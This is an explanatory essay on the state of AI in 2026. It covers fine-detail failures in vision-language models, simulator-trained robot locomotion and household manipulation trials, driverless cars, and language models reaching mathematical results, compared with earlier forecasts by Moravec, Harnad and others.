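Zhan and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model, keeps fine visual detail when it cuts a picture into patches but loses it while condensing the patches into tokens. The coarseness of the input is a common suspect because image models cut the picture into square patches, and anything smaller than a patch leaves only a faint trace in the numbers that describe it. They tested the model with patterns of fine stripes, comparing the numbers just after the cutting with those at the end of its visual part, where the tokens pass to the language part. Just after the cutting, a simple statistical method could recover patterns with more than 16 light-dark pairs per token. By the end, it could recover only patterns with less than one pair per token, and the numbers for two fine patterns that differed only in having their light and dark stripes swapped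 had become almost identical.

The training may also be responsible. Many of these visual networks learned by matching web photographs to their captions. A caption might read "morning market in Hanoi", but it would hardly ever mention that the third stall has six baskets. A network that discards the baskets therefore matches captions just as well as one that keeps them, just as an ImageNet network could ignore the number of leopards. The stripe result fits this explanation, but Zhan and colleagues did not train a second network on richer descriptions, so their experiment doesn't show whether the captions caused the loss or whether any network of this design would lose the same detail.

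For counting, the visual information seems to survive but go unused. Zhan and colleagues drew between 6 and 20 objects in a strip ten tokens wide and trained a simple classifier to read the number from the model's own finished visual tokens. The classifier was right on every test strip. When asked to count the same strips, the model was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer objects than tokens, 27% of the time at one object per token, and never when the objects were more crowded than that. The classifier had a somewhat easier task, since it chose among only seven possible numbers and had trained on 45 similar strips for each, but a gap between 100% and zero is hard to explain that way. The fault here is mostly in the language part of the model, which fails to use the information in the visual tokens.

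The same researchers' remedy first estimates how much fine detail a picture contains and enlarges the picture accordingly before the model receives it. Enlarging adds no information, but it spreads the same detail over more tokens. This step alone raised Kimi K3's score on the children's puzzles from 55% to 74% and Qwen's from 47% to 71%. The model can then request close-ups, each shown with the whole picture beside it because a close-up alone is easy to misplace. On 50 of the puzzles, Qwen matched an enlarged detail to its place in the scene 72% of the time with both views, and between 40% and 58% of the time with only the close-up.

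Enlarging every picture is not a good substitute for the full method. When Zhan and colleagues gave every picture the same number of tokens, Kimi K3 averaged 79% over five vision tests at about 2,000 tokens and 74% at about 5,000. The full method did little to improve scores on CountQA, a test of counting things in photographs, where Qwen got slightly worse.

A model that has met the phrase "a dog's four legs" thousands of times may also answer "four" from habit, whatever the picture shows. VLMsAreBiased, a 2025 test, checks for this with altered pictures of familiar things, such as an animal with an extra leg or a well-known logo with an extra stripe. Zhan and colleagues ran it on the same four models.

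| Score, % | Children's puzzles, plain | Children's puzzles, full method | Altered pictures, plain | Altered pictures, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 55 | 81 | 46 | 61 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47 | 78 | 62 | 89 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 68 | 48 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34 | 59 | 43 | 60 |

Every model did better on the altered pictures with a clearer view, so some of the habit is probably guessing to make up for poor sight. Kimi K3 was the best of the four at the puzzles but nearly the worst at the altered pictures, where it stayed well behind Qwen even with the full method. Poor sight and a strong habit therefore seem to be separate faults.

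Chen and colleagues blame language in a different way. They read Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning on questions it had failed and found it describing shapes in words where a person would simply compare them. In one puzzle, three winding lines lead from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. The model described a route for each line, but it switched to the wrong line at a crossing and swapped two of the bins. This is an interpretation of examples, not a controlled test, and another result in the same paper seems to conflict with it. If putting things into words were the main trouble, a model that answers by drawing on the picture should do better. Chen and colleagues gave 280 of the questions to three image generators, and the best solved 18%. None solved a single maze. These were different systems and were marked differently, so the comparison is loose, but drawing clearly did not solve the problem.

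Spatial words are a separate difficulty for models. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tested whether models could point to an item on a screenshot given its relation to something else, such as being inside it or partly hidden by it. People got 96.9% right on a carefully checked set of 185 items, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 32%. In most errors, the model pointed at neither of the two plausible places. When models did point at one of the two, they chose the right one only about 55% of the time for "inside" and "hidden", which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The word had no measurable effect on that choice, so better pointing would not fix the problem.

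Some of these faults are shrinking quickly in models that can use tools. In August, *VIALS* (2026) tested models on life-science images, giving them only the picture and the question. The best two averaged 26.5%, and no model got more than 17% of the tasks right on all three attempts. In November, Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reran the benchmark with newer models that could also crop, measure and run code. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 103 of the 161 tasks (64%) right on all three attempts. The models and the tools changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but finished only one point ahead.

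### When recognition and vision arrived

| | Demonstration | Parity | Dependable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 for 1,000 categories; much earlier for narrow sets | 2015, on ImageNet | 1990s for narrow jobs; mid-2010s for photo search |
| Transcribing speech | 1952 for digits; 1992 for continuous speech | 2016–17, on calls between strangers | Quiet dictation, but not yet children or noisy rooms |
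| General vision | 2022–23 | Close on easy questions; not yet on children's puzzles | Not yet |

Recognition came earlier for narrow tasks than for broad ones. Bell Labs researchers had a neural network reading handwritten postcodes by 1989, and banks used its successors to read cheques in the 1990s, long before any program could handle a thousand kinds of object. As with dictation, the products were useful before programs matched people on the broader task, because banks could send doubtful cheques to a clerk.

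General vision was demonstrated in 2022 or 2023, when DeepMind's Flamingo and then OpenAI's GPT-4 answered open questions about photographs without being prepared for those questions. Parity with people is harder to date. In the November study, the best of the four models scored 81% on the full set of children's puzzles, with help, compared with 94% for adults. The leading closed models may well do better, and the gap could close soon, since resizing the pictures alone raised the four models' scores by 15 to 24 points.

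How reliable a vision system must be depends on the consequences of its mistakes. A phone that mislabels one holiday photograph in fifty is still useful. A machine that has to find the glass behind the kettle and judge that it is too near the edge must be right every time, and the models on Google's exam faced the same demand. The best model passed 92.4% of the families of easy questions, and most of the remaining errors across the exam were visual.

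## Moving and handling: robots outran people before they could do housework

A robot that can see the glass behind the kettle still has to walk to the counter and pick the glass up, and walking has improved much faster than handling. In April 2026 a humanoid robot (one with two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions) ran a half-marathon faster than any person has. Five months later, humanoids from the American company Figure tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in homes they had never entered, and they failed 44% of the time. Engineers had found an efficient way to train legs, but it works much less well for hands.

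### Training legs in a simulator

Legged robots still had trouble staying upright in 2015, when DARPA held the final of its Robotics Challenge on a course that simulated a nuclear accident. Each robot had an hour to drive a small vehicle, climb out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble and climb stairs, while DARPA interrupted the radio link to its operators. Robots fell getting out of the vehicle, at the door and on the rubble, and the videos of the falls became better known than the winner. Three of the 23 teams completed every task, and the runner-up took 50 minutes and 26 seconds.

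Most of those robots ran on hand-written programs that calculated each step from a model of the body and the ground. If the ground or the weight of the door differed from the model, the calculation was wrong and the robot could fall. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error using a numerical score, has since replaced much of that hand-programming, and the trials take place in simulation.

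Engineers first give a physics simulator the length and weight of each of the robot's limbs, the strength of each motor and how far each joint bends. They then simulate several thousand copies of the robot at once on a graphics processor, all controlled by one small neural network. About fifty times a second, the network receives each copy's joint angles and speeds, the tilt of its body and the speed the operator wants, and outputs a target angle for every joint. At the start the outputs are random, so all the copies fall over.

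At every step the program gives each copy a score, called the reward. A common main term is

r = exp(−(v − v\*)² / 0.25)

where v is the copy's speed and v\* the wanted speed, in metres per second. If the wanted speed is 1, a copy moving at 0.9 earns 0.96, a copy moving at 0.5 earns 0.37, and one that stands still earns 0.02. Smaller terms subtract points for jerky movement and high energy use. A copy that falls stops earning, so over a 20-second run a copy that stays up can collect 1,000 points, while one that falls after two seconds can collect at most 100.

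The program also adds a little random variation to every output, so some copies push off harder with the left foot than others. It then adjusts the network's weights to make the variations that led to high totals more likely, and repeats this until the copies walk.

A network trained this way could still fail on a real robot, because no simulator gets friction or motor strength exactly right. Engineers therefore vary the conditions for each simulated copy of the robot. One copy walks on ice and another on rubber, one carries three extra kilograms in its chest, one has a weak knee motor, and some are occasionally shoved sideways. A network that stays upright in all these conditions will probably stay upright in the real world too. The engineers then copy its weights to the physical robot, often with no further training.

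In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich and the chip company Nvidia used thousands of simulated copies of a four-legged robot to train it to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty. Humanoids need more guidance, so developers often add recordings of people and give each copy extra points for moving as a person would. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a whole-body controller trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and in simulation. The controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

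### From six finishers to a record

Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots and people in April 2025. Twenty-one robots started and six finished, according to Mukherjee's *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (2026). All six took more than two and a half hours. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that most of the robots could hardly move without operators guiding them.

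A year later more than 100 teams entered. The winner, a robot from the Chinese company Honor, finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record of 57:20. It steered itself over a course with slopes and nearly 90-degree turns. Only about 40% of the robots could run without remote control. The organisers multiplied the times of the others by 1.2. Staff could intervene with the self-steering robots in just four kinds of situation.

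Sprinting improved at a similar rate. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games in 2025, the best time for 100 metres was over 12 seconds. At the second, in August 2026, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 9.39, then 8.86, then 8.64 seconds, as Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) and Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reported. Usain Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds. Robots also beat the human records for 400 metres, 1,500 metres and the high jump, though Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* points out that they competed under their own rules and conditions.

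Better training was part of the reason, but Zhao Mingguo of Tsinghua University told China Today that motors, joints and cooling had also improved. Some teams circulated liquid through the main joints to keep them at about 60°C instead of 70 to 80°C.

Running speed is also a narrow measure of how well a robot moves, much as naming dog breeds was a narrow measure of sight. After its 8.86-second run, Tiangong Ultra hit the padded barrier behind the finish line and fell, with sparks flying from its waist. Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering in Los Angeles, said in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) that the harder questions are whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes. A robot in a kitchen with a toddler needs those abilities far more than it needs to run at 42 kilometres an hour.

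### Why hands learn from people

Random movements of a simulated leg sometimes carry the body forward a little, and training can reward that progress. But two simulated hands moving at random will almost never fold a shirt, so robots usually learn manipulation from human demonstrations.

An operator controls the robot's arms remotely, with a headset or a matching pair of handles, while a computer records the camera pictures and joint positions. After hundreds or thousands of repetitions, a network trains on the recordings. At each moment it predicts the operator's next movements from the pictures, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and recorded movements. In many recent systems the network has already trained on pictures and text from the web, and some of these systems represent the robot's movements as tokens, as they do words.

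Copying has a weakness that trial and error avoids. The recordings mostly show towels where a competent operator has just put them. If the robot grips a centimetre too far to the left, the next picture differs slightly from anything in the recordings, so the next movement is slightly worse, and the errors grow. Developers reduce the problem by also recording recoveries from mistakes, but this takes more of the operators' time. Language models train on billions of pages that people had already written. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that robot data requires either a physical robot doing the task or a very good simulation, and both are slow and expensive.

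Housework is harder to simulate well than walking, which needs little more than a floor, because the simulator must also model the contents of people's homes. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a mug, but a towel can take countless shapes, so a simulator has to track thousands of points on it, including layers that rub against each other. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* says that cloth has no fixed geometry for a robot to memorise and no single correct place to grasp it, and that a slight slip of a finger can make it bunch or fall. Touch depends on how a soft fingertip deforms against a surface, which simulators only approximate. In a cluttered drawer, pulling one spoon moves everything else, and a small error in the simulated friction changes where things end up.

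Simulation can still work for single rigid objects. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube, but the hand succeeded only about a fifth of the time on the hardest scrambles.

### Housework in unfamiliar homes

In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded 50 out of 50 towels that it had not handled before, but took about 25 minutes on each. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds learned robot models, wrote in *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge in robotics was no longer dexterity but doing even simple tasks in a new place with new objects.

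In September 2026, Figure tested for this problem by renting 30 homes around San Francisco and sending in robots running its new model, Helix 2.5. The robots had trained on the three chores elsewhere, but never in these homes or with these toys, towels and bedding. According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, by Tencent's technology desk (腾讯科技), tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, partial success earned no credit, and a single safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure.

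*机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (爱范儿, 2026) reports that Figure's robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Figure also tested a model with the same design and chore training, but without the first stage of training on a huge collection of human behaviour, and it succeeded in 9%. Figure ran the test itself and chose the chores, but the rules were stricter than usual, and lenient marking would not easily explain the gap between the two models, since both faced the same rules. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, still calls 56% insufficient for everyday chores.

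Tests of this size on real robots are rare. *X2Real* (2026) attributes the high cost of large tests to the fact that every trial needs a robot, somebody to reset the room and somebody to watch for accidents. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes typical published tests as narrow, usually with fewer than 15 trials each.

Academic benchmarks mostly give lower numbers than Figure's. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared twelve control models for humanoids on tasks that combine walking and handling objects. The model that did best on unfamiliar tasks succeeded in 80.2% of familiar ones and 25.2% of unfamiliar ones. In unfamiliar surroundings, the best average was 15.5%. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five general robot models on tasks that require common sense, such as picking up a partly hidden object, and none scored above 30% on any task.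 The AI Index reports that the best team in a 2025 contest completed 12.4% of household tasks. The households were simulated, although the report's summary calls the tasks "real household tasks" and the figure is often repeated with that description.

### A general model at the controls

A striking result in 2026 came from a model that nobody had trained to control a robot arm. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 three camera views, the ability to run code and direct control of an arm with a two-finger gripper. The model looked, moved the arm, looked again and changed its plan if necessary. The researchers compared it with two specialised robot models, π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action, on twelve tabletop tasks with nine attempts at each. The times below are averages over the successful attempts.

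| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a Rubik's cube to the left of a bowl | 5 of 9, 18 s | 9 of 9, 20 s | 9 of 9, 94 s |
| Nest cups inside the largest one | 1 of 9, 25 s | 3 of 9, 38 s | 9 of 9, 262 s |
| Push four cubes into a row with a spatula | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9, 601 s |
| All twelve tasks | 30 of 108, 62 s | 49 of 108, 44 s | 104 of 108, 280 s |

The general model's advantage was largest on tasks that needed some reasoning. The specialised models sometimes picked up the hammer when told to put away every tool except the hammer. The general model also found techniques it had not been given. It pushed a flat book to the edge of the table so that the gripper could grasp it. To lift a fruit that was too wide for the gripper, it pinned the fruit against something heavier and slid the gripper underneath.

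It was also very slow. Of the 280 seconds, the arm spent 69 moving and the model spent 211 reasoning. The arm took ten minutes to push four cubes into a row, which a person would do in a few seconds. Bagherieh and colleagues say the method is not yet practical, but they argue that a fast robot that fails every other task isn't practical either.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The general model could clear an error and carry on after a collision stopped the arm, while a collision ended an attempt by either specialised model. None of the twelve tasks involved cloth, and the arm stood at a table. In simulated tasks for two arms, the general model succeeded only 26.4% of the time at first, but 84.1% after practising each task and keeping notes on what had worked. The rate of improvement may matter more than these scores. On 120 simulated tasks, with the same cameras and controls, the older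 Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 35.2% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in 82.8%. If this continues, manipulation will partly depend on progress in general models. Moravec had almost the reverse order in mind, in which reasoning would be added to robots that already had working hands.

### Robots at work and the people behind them

Robots handle things dependably in factories, because engineers can arrange for each part to arrive in the same place. Salvador cites an industry count of five million industrial robots in 2025, nearly all of types much older than humanoids. Figure 02, one of the few humanoids with a record of real work, loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina for ten months in 2025. It worked behind additional safety barriers and moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds.

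Company demonstrations of household robots are well ahead of routine use in homes. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) describes a Figure robot that emptied and refilled a dishwasher in four minutes, taking 61 actions without help. One demonstration doesn't show how often the robot succeeds. If each action worked 99 times in 100 and the robot couldn't correct its mistakes, it would finish all 61 about 54% of the time. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a wheeled humanoid, the SeeLight S1, that served a breakfast of bread and microwaved chicken in under eight minutes. It did this in a model apartment, but 100 of the robots have gone into household testing.

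Buyers can already order some of these machines, which come with human help. 1X sells early access to its NEO robot for $20,000, or $499 a month. NEO arrives with basic abilities, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise complicated tasks. A chore finished by a remote operator isn't evidence of what the robot can do on its own. Start-ups also offer humanoids as cleaners, for €26 an hour in a case that Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) covers. Experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption to take years.

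Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University writes in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) that no robot can yet reliably do the whole laundry, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to running the machine, hanging everything up, and then folding and ironing it.

### Can a robot become dexterous without touch?

Rodney Brooks, who had set the dexterity of a six-year-old as one of his goals for AI, thinks the companies building humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he predicted that today's humanoids would not become dexterous despite the hundreds of millions of dollars, or perhaps billions, being spent on their training.

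His argument starts from the human hand, whose smooth skin contains about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. He describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips tried to pick up and light a match. She could see the match and her muscles worked, but she fumbled and took several times as long as usual. Yet the companies train their robots mainly on video of people working or recordings of remote operators, and both leave out most of what a hand feels.

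Brooks argues that deep learning's successes elsewhere depended on methods suited to each kind of data, as well as on more data. Speech recognisers benefited from decades of engineering on how to turn sound into useful numbers, and image networks have a structure that suits pictures. Nobody has comparable experience in capturing and storing touch, so in his view developers have no good way to collect the data they need. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), covering the argument for Fortune, quotes him calling the idea of humanoids as all-purpose helpers "pure fantasy thinking".

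The best evidence on the other side comes from *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, in which Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested robots in four kinds of new situation that only recordings of people had covered. Adding these recordings hardly helped when a model had first trained on a small or uniform collection of robot data, but it helped a good deal once that collection was large and diverse enough. If this is right, an early failure to learn from human video shows little about what a larger model could learn from it. Figure's rise from 9% to 56% also supports this.

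The work of remote operators also supports the developers' view. Operators often fold clothes through a robot's cameras without feeling what the robot touches, so the pictures must contain enough information for that job. But this argument covers only what operators can do remotely, and they tend to be slow and clumsy at anything delicate.

Much of the disagreement is about which tasks count. Toys, towels and duvets are large and don't need a precise grip. Brooks's list for a six-year-old included tying shoelaces and finding things by feel in a bag, which are much harder than anything in these tests. Figure's demonstrations also didn't test whether cameras are enough, because they used its Figure 03 model, which has touch sensors in its hands. The company credits those sensors and its palm cameras with letting the robot pick out single pills, so at least one of the companies Brooks criticised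 seems to agree that touch is useful. Brooks doubts that anyone can gather touch data in the quantities that made learning from video work, and that question was still unsettled in 2026.

### Driving

Driving combines perception with simple movements. The driver operates a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake, and does not have to handle anything outside the car. Almost all of the difficulty is in seeing what is around the car and predicting what it will do. If Levy and Murnane had been right that the driver's stream of sights and sounds was the obstacle, automated driving should have come later than robotic manipulation.

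DARPA's Urban Challenge, held in November 2007 on a disused air force base in California, required driverless cars to cover about 60 miles in under six hours. They had to obey traffic law, merge, park and take their turn at junctions while sharing the roads with other robots and professionally driven cars. Six of the eleven finalists finished. The winner, a Carnegie Mellon car called Boss, averaged about 14 miles an hour. The course had no pedestrians, and the organisers had given the teams a map.

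In October 2020, thirteen years after that demonstration, Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona. The AI Index puts Waymo's fleet at roughly 2,500 cars in late 2025, making about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities. In California, paid driverless trips rose from almost none in mid-2023 to about 284,000 a week. Baidu's Apollo Go, in China, provided around 11 million rides in 2025, up from 1.5 million in 2022.

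Waymo has published a comparison of its crashes up to September 2025 with the number expected of human drivers over the same miles in the same areas. Summed across categories, Waymo had 94 crashes with a reported injury, about 81% fewer than the 501 expected of human drivers. The largest gap is in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 8 against 198. Levy and Murnane's example of what a computer could not do, a left turn across oncoming traffic, is an intersection manoeuvre. The smallest gap among the common types is in rear-end collisions, with 44 against 76.

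These are the company's own figures, so they deserve some caution, but the gap is too wide for small flaws in the method to explain. They also apply only to places Waymo chose, which mostly have good weather, and a family in Minnesota could not have relied on Waymo's cars in January 2026. People off-site can also help a car that gets stuck.

### When movement arrived

| | Demonstration | Parity | Dependable use |
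|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 1996, when Honda showed a self-contained walking humanoid | 2026 for running speed; not yet for moving safely among people | About 2020 for four-legged inspection robots; not yet for humanoids in homes |
| Driving | 2007 for streets with traffic | By 2025 on crash rates, in Waymo's cities | 2020 in part of Phoenix; 2025 in several cities |
| Manipulation | 2010 for folding unfamiliar towels | Not yet for housework | 1960s for parts in fixed positions; not yet in homes |

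The parity date for locomotion is the least secure of these, because it depends on accepting a race as a fair test. Somebody who required robots to cope with stairs, wet leaves and a dog underfoot would leave that cell empty.

Moravec expected a universal robot by 2010 that could find and handle most household objects, and that ability is now sixteen years late. The first forecast to give running and laundry separate dates also got their order wrong. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a machine to fold laundry as well as a person several years before a two-legged robot could beat people in a five-kilometre race, but the running robot came first.

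## Language and reasoning without a body

In 2020, six years before Figure's robots tidied strangers' living rooms, GPT-3 could translate sentences, answer trivia questions and do sums. It had no camera, microphone or limbs, and nobody had built it for any of these tasks. GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text.

### Predicting the next word

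A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. From the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The formula used on an image network's scores then turns these scores into probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The glass rolled off the table and", and the vocabulary has only four tokens.

| Next token | Score | Probability |
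|---|---|---|
| fell | 4 | 70% |
| broke | 3 | 26% |
| bounced | 1 | 4% |
| sang | −2 | 0.2% |

If the next word in the original text was "broke", the error is −log 0.26, or 1.35. The program then adjusts the weights by backpropagation, as it does with photographs. If the adjustment raises the score for "broke" from 3 to 3.5, its probability rises to 37% and the error falls to 1.0. To write text of its own, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

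A language model learns by predicting words in a text, and the text already contains the right answers. Unlike the images in ImageNet, the text doesn't need to be labeled by people, so a model can train on much of the public web.

Predicting the next word well sometimes takes more than grammar. For example, a story might say that Anna puts her keys in the drawer and goes out, and that her brother then moves them to the shelf. The story continues, "When Anna came back, she looked for her keys in the". The next word is probably "drawer", even though the story mentioned the shelf last, and a network that predicts it must somehow keep track of what Anna has missed. Training lowers the network's prediction error but doesn't specify how the network should do this.

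### One system, many tasks

OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It had ten times as many weights as any earlier model of its type. To give it a task, a user wrote the beginning of a suitable text, such as three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word. The most probable continuation was the French for the fourth word. The weights stayed the same from one task to the next, yet GPT-3 sometimes did nearly as well as systems trained specifically for that task.

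Model size made a large difference. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, while a smaller version with 13 billion weights got only about half right. But GPT-3 got only 80% of three-digit additions right and about a quarter of four-digit ones, so it had not learned to add numbers of any length. It also struggled with some other tests, and a few test questions had probably been on web pages it trained on.

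Over the next two years, OpenAI trained its models further on good answers that people had written and on people's rankings of the models' answers. The models could then follow a plain instruction without examples, and OpenAI released the result as ChatGPT in November 2022.

Generality, one of the three meanings of integration, therefore arrived with language models. It was modest in 2020, but it came two or three years before general vision, and today's general vision systems are built around language models. Nobody had produced it by connecting a translation module to an arithmetic module, and GPT-3 had no senses to connect. Researchers who expected a general mind to come from combining separately finished abilities had assumed there was no other way, but GPT-3 reached a limited kind of generality without doing so.

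### Practising on answers that a program can check

Predicting web text is an odd way to learn to reason, because much of the web gives answers without the working, and some of those answers are wrong. One improvement was to let the model write out its steps. Each step becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next, so it does not have to jump straight to the answer. In 2022, Google researchers gave a large model a few examples with worked solutions instead of only answers, and its score on school math word problems rose from 18% to 57%.

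The larger gain came from practice. Suppose a model must find the remainder when 7 to the power of 100 is divided by 5. It writes sixteen solutions, with some random variation. A small program compares each final answer with the correct one, which is 1, and finds that five are right. Training then makes the steps in those five solutions more probable and the steps in the other eleven less probable, and the process repeats with another problem. Simulated legs learn to walk by the same trial and error. The method works because a model already trained on text gets some problems right by chance or from patterns it has learned, whereas two simulated hands handling a shirt almost never succeed that way.

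In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek isolated the effect by applying only this kind of practice to a model that had learned to predict text. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to 71%. The method needs problems with checkable answers, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming, and it can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

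### Mathematics in 2026

南 (2026), in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*, notes that the best models were poor at basic mathematics until recently. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A year later they were settling research problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős (OpenAI, 2026). In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each inner point has four neighbours at that distance. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, each has twelve, because a point five steps away along a line, or three steps along and four up, is exactly one unit away. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could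 do much better than well-chosen grids. Precisely, for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+δ) once n was large enough. The model constructed arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed δ, however large n gets.

Mathematicians checked and simplified the argument in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). According to that paper, the model produced the proof in one shot, and people then used OpenAI's Codex software to improve the presentation. The model used tools from algebraic number theory that specialists already had. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto thought its advantage was that it could keep going longer in unpromising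 territory without getting overwhelmed.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This counts as an answer under the institute's official statement of the problem.

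On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that it gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the Lean community certified it the next day, and that Alpöge published no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He had guided Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

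Moravec would probably have been surprised mainly by the date of these proofs, since he expected programs to be superhuman at reasoning by the 2030s. He was wrong about how programs would acquire everyday knowledge. In 1991 he wrote that AI programs had "no shred of common sense", and that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he expected robots to solve this problem. A third-generation robot, asked why there were candles on the table, would consult its simulation of the house and its owner, and answer that the owner likes candlelit dinners. He thought that reasoning programs would get meaningful symbols only by joining such robots.

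In 2022, ChatGPT could explain why there might be candles on a dinner table, without a robot body or a programmed simulator. It could not have said who put the candles on a particular table, whereas Moravec's robot would know because it had put them there itself. Still, most of what Moravec meant by common sense turned out to be available in text.

### Harnad's dictionary

Stevan Harnad's objection to reasoning without senses was more fundamental than Moravec's. In a 1990 paper, he imagines someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains one unknown sign with other unknown signs, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad points out that scholars could decipher dead languages because they already had a first language and experience of the world. A program that works only with symbols has neither, so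 its symbols mean nothing to it.

He was building on the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who gives fluent answers to Chinese questions by following written rules, without understanding any Chinese.

A machine's performance cannot refute a claim like this, since the man in the story performs perfectly. But Harnad also made forecasts about performance. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, argued that even the ability to write letters draws on the ability to perceive and act, because people write about real objects and events. Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*, was more definite. A computer questioned closely about the practical details of sensing and moving was "not even likely to give a good showing", however rich its database.

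That forecast failed in ordinary conversation. The first ChatGPT usually gave a sensible answer when asked how to carry a full bowl of soup upstairs, or why wet shoelaces are hard to undo. A related forecast failed even faster. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", got poor answers, and thought the task beyond any pure language model, but by then GPT-3 was already doing two-digit sums.

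In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admitted that he was surprised by what ChatGPT can do, and said that nobody could honestly claim to have expected it and that nobody understands how it does it. He still denied that ChatGPT understands. He guessed that language itself, at this scale, contains helpful regularities, and that they are there because the people who wrote the text had senses. In *Vector Grounding?* he allowed that a language model that was also a robot, able to recognise and handle the things its basic words refer to, "would have a shot at it".

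In the same reply, he calls mathematics purely the manipulation of symbols whose shapes are arbitrary, so the proofs of 2026 don't count against his position. A Lean checker manipulates symbols by rule, just as the man in Searle's Chinese room does, and it can check a proof about prime numbers without understanding them.

Researchers still disagree about whether meaning can be second-hand. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) sides with Harnad and argues that language models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, because people have already done all the grounding. It adds that models can only lose some of that grounding, by making things up. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They argue that an internal state can refer to rainstorms if it carries information about them and if training preserved it for that reason, and that neither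 condition requires a body. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) similarly suggests that the right patterns of words are enough for meaning, provided the world caused those patterns in the right way.

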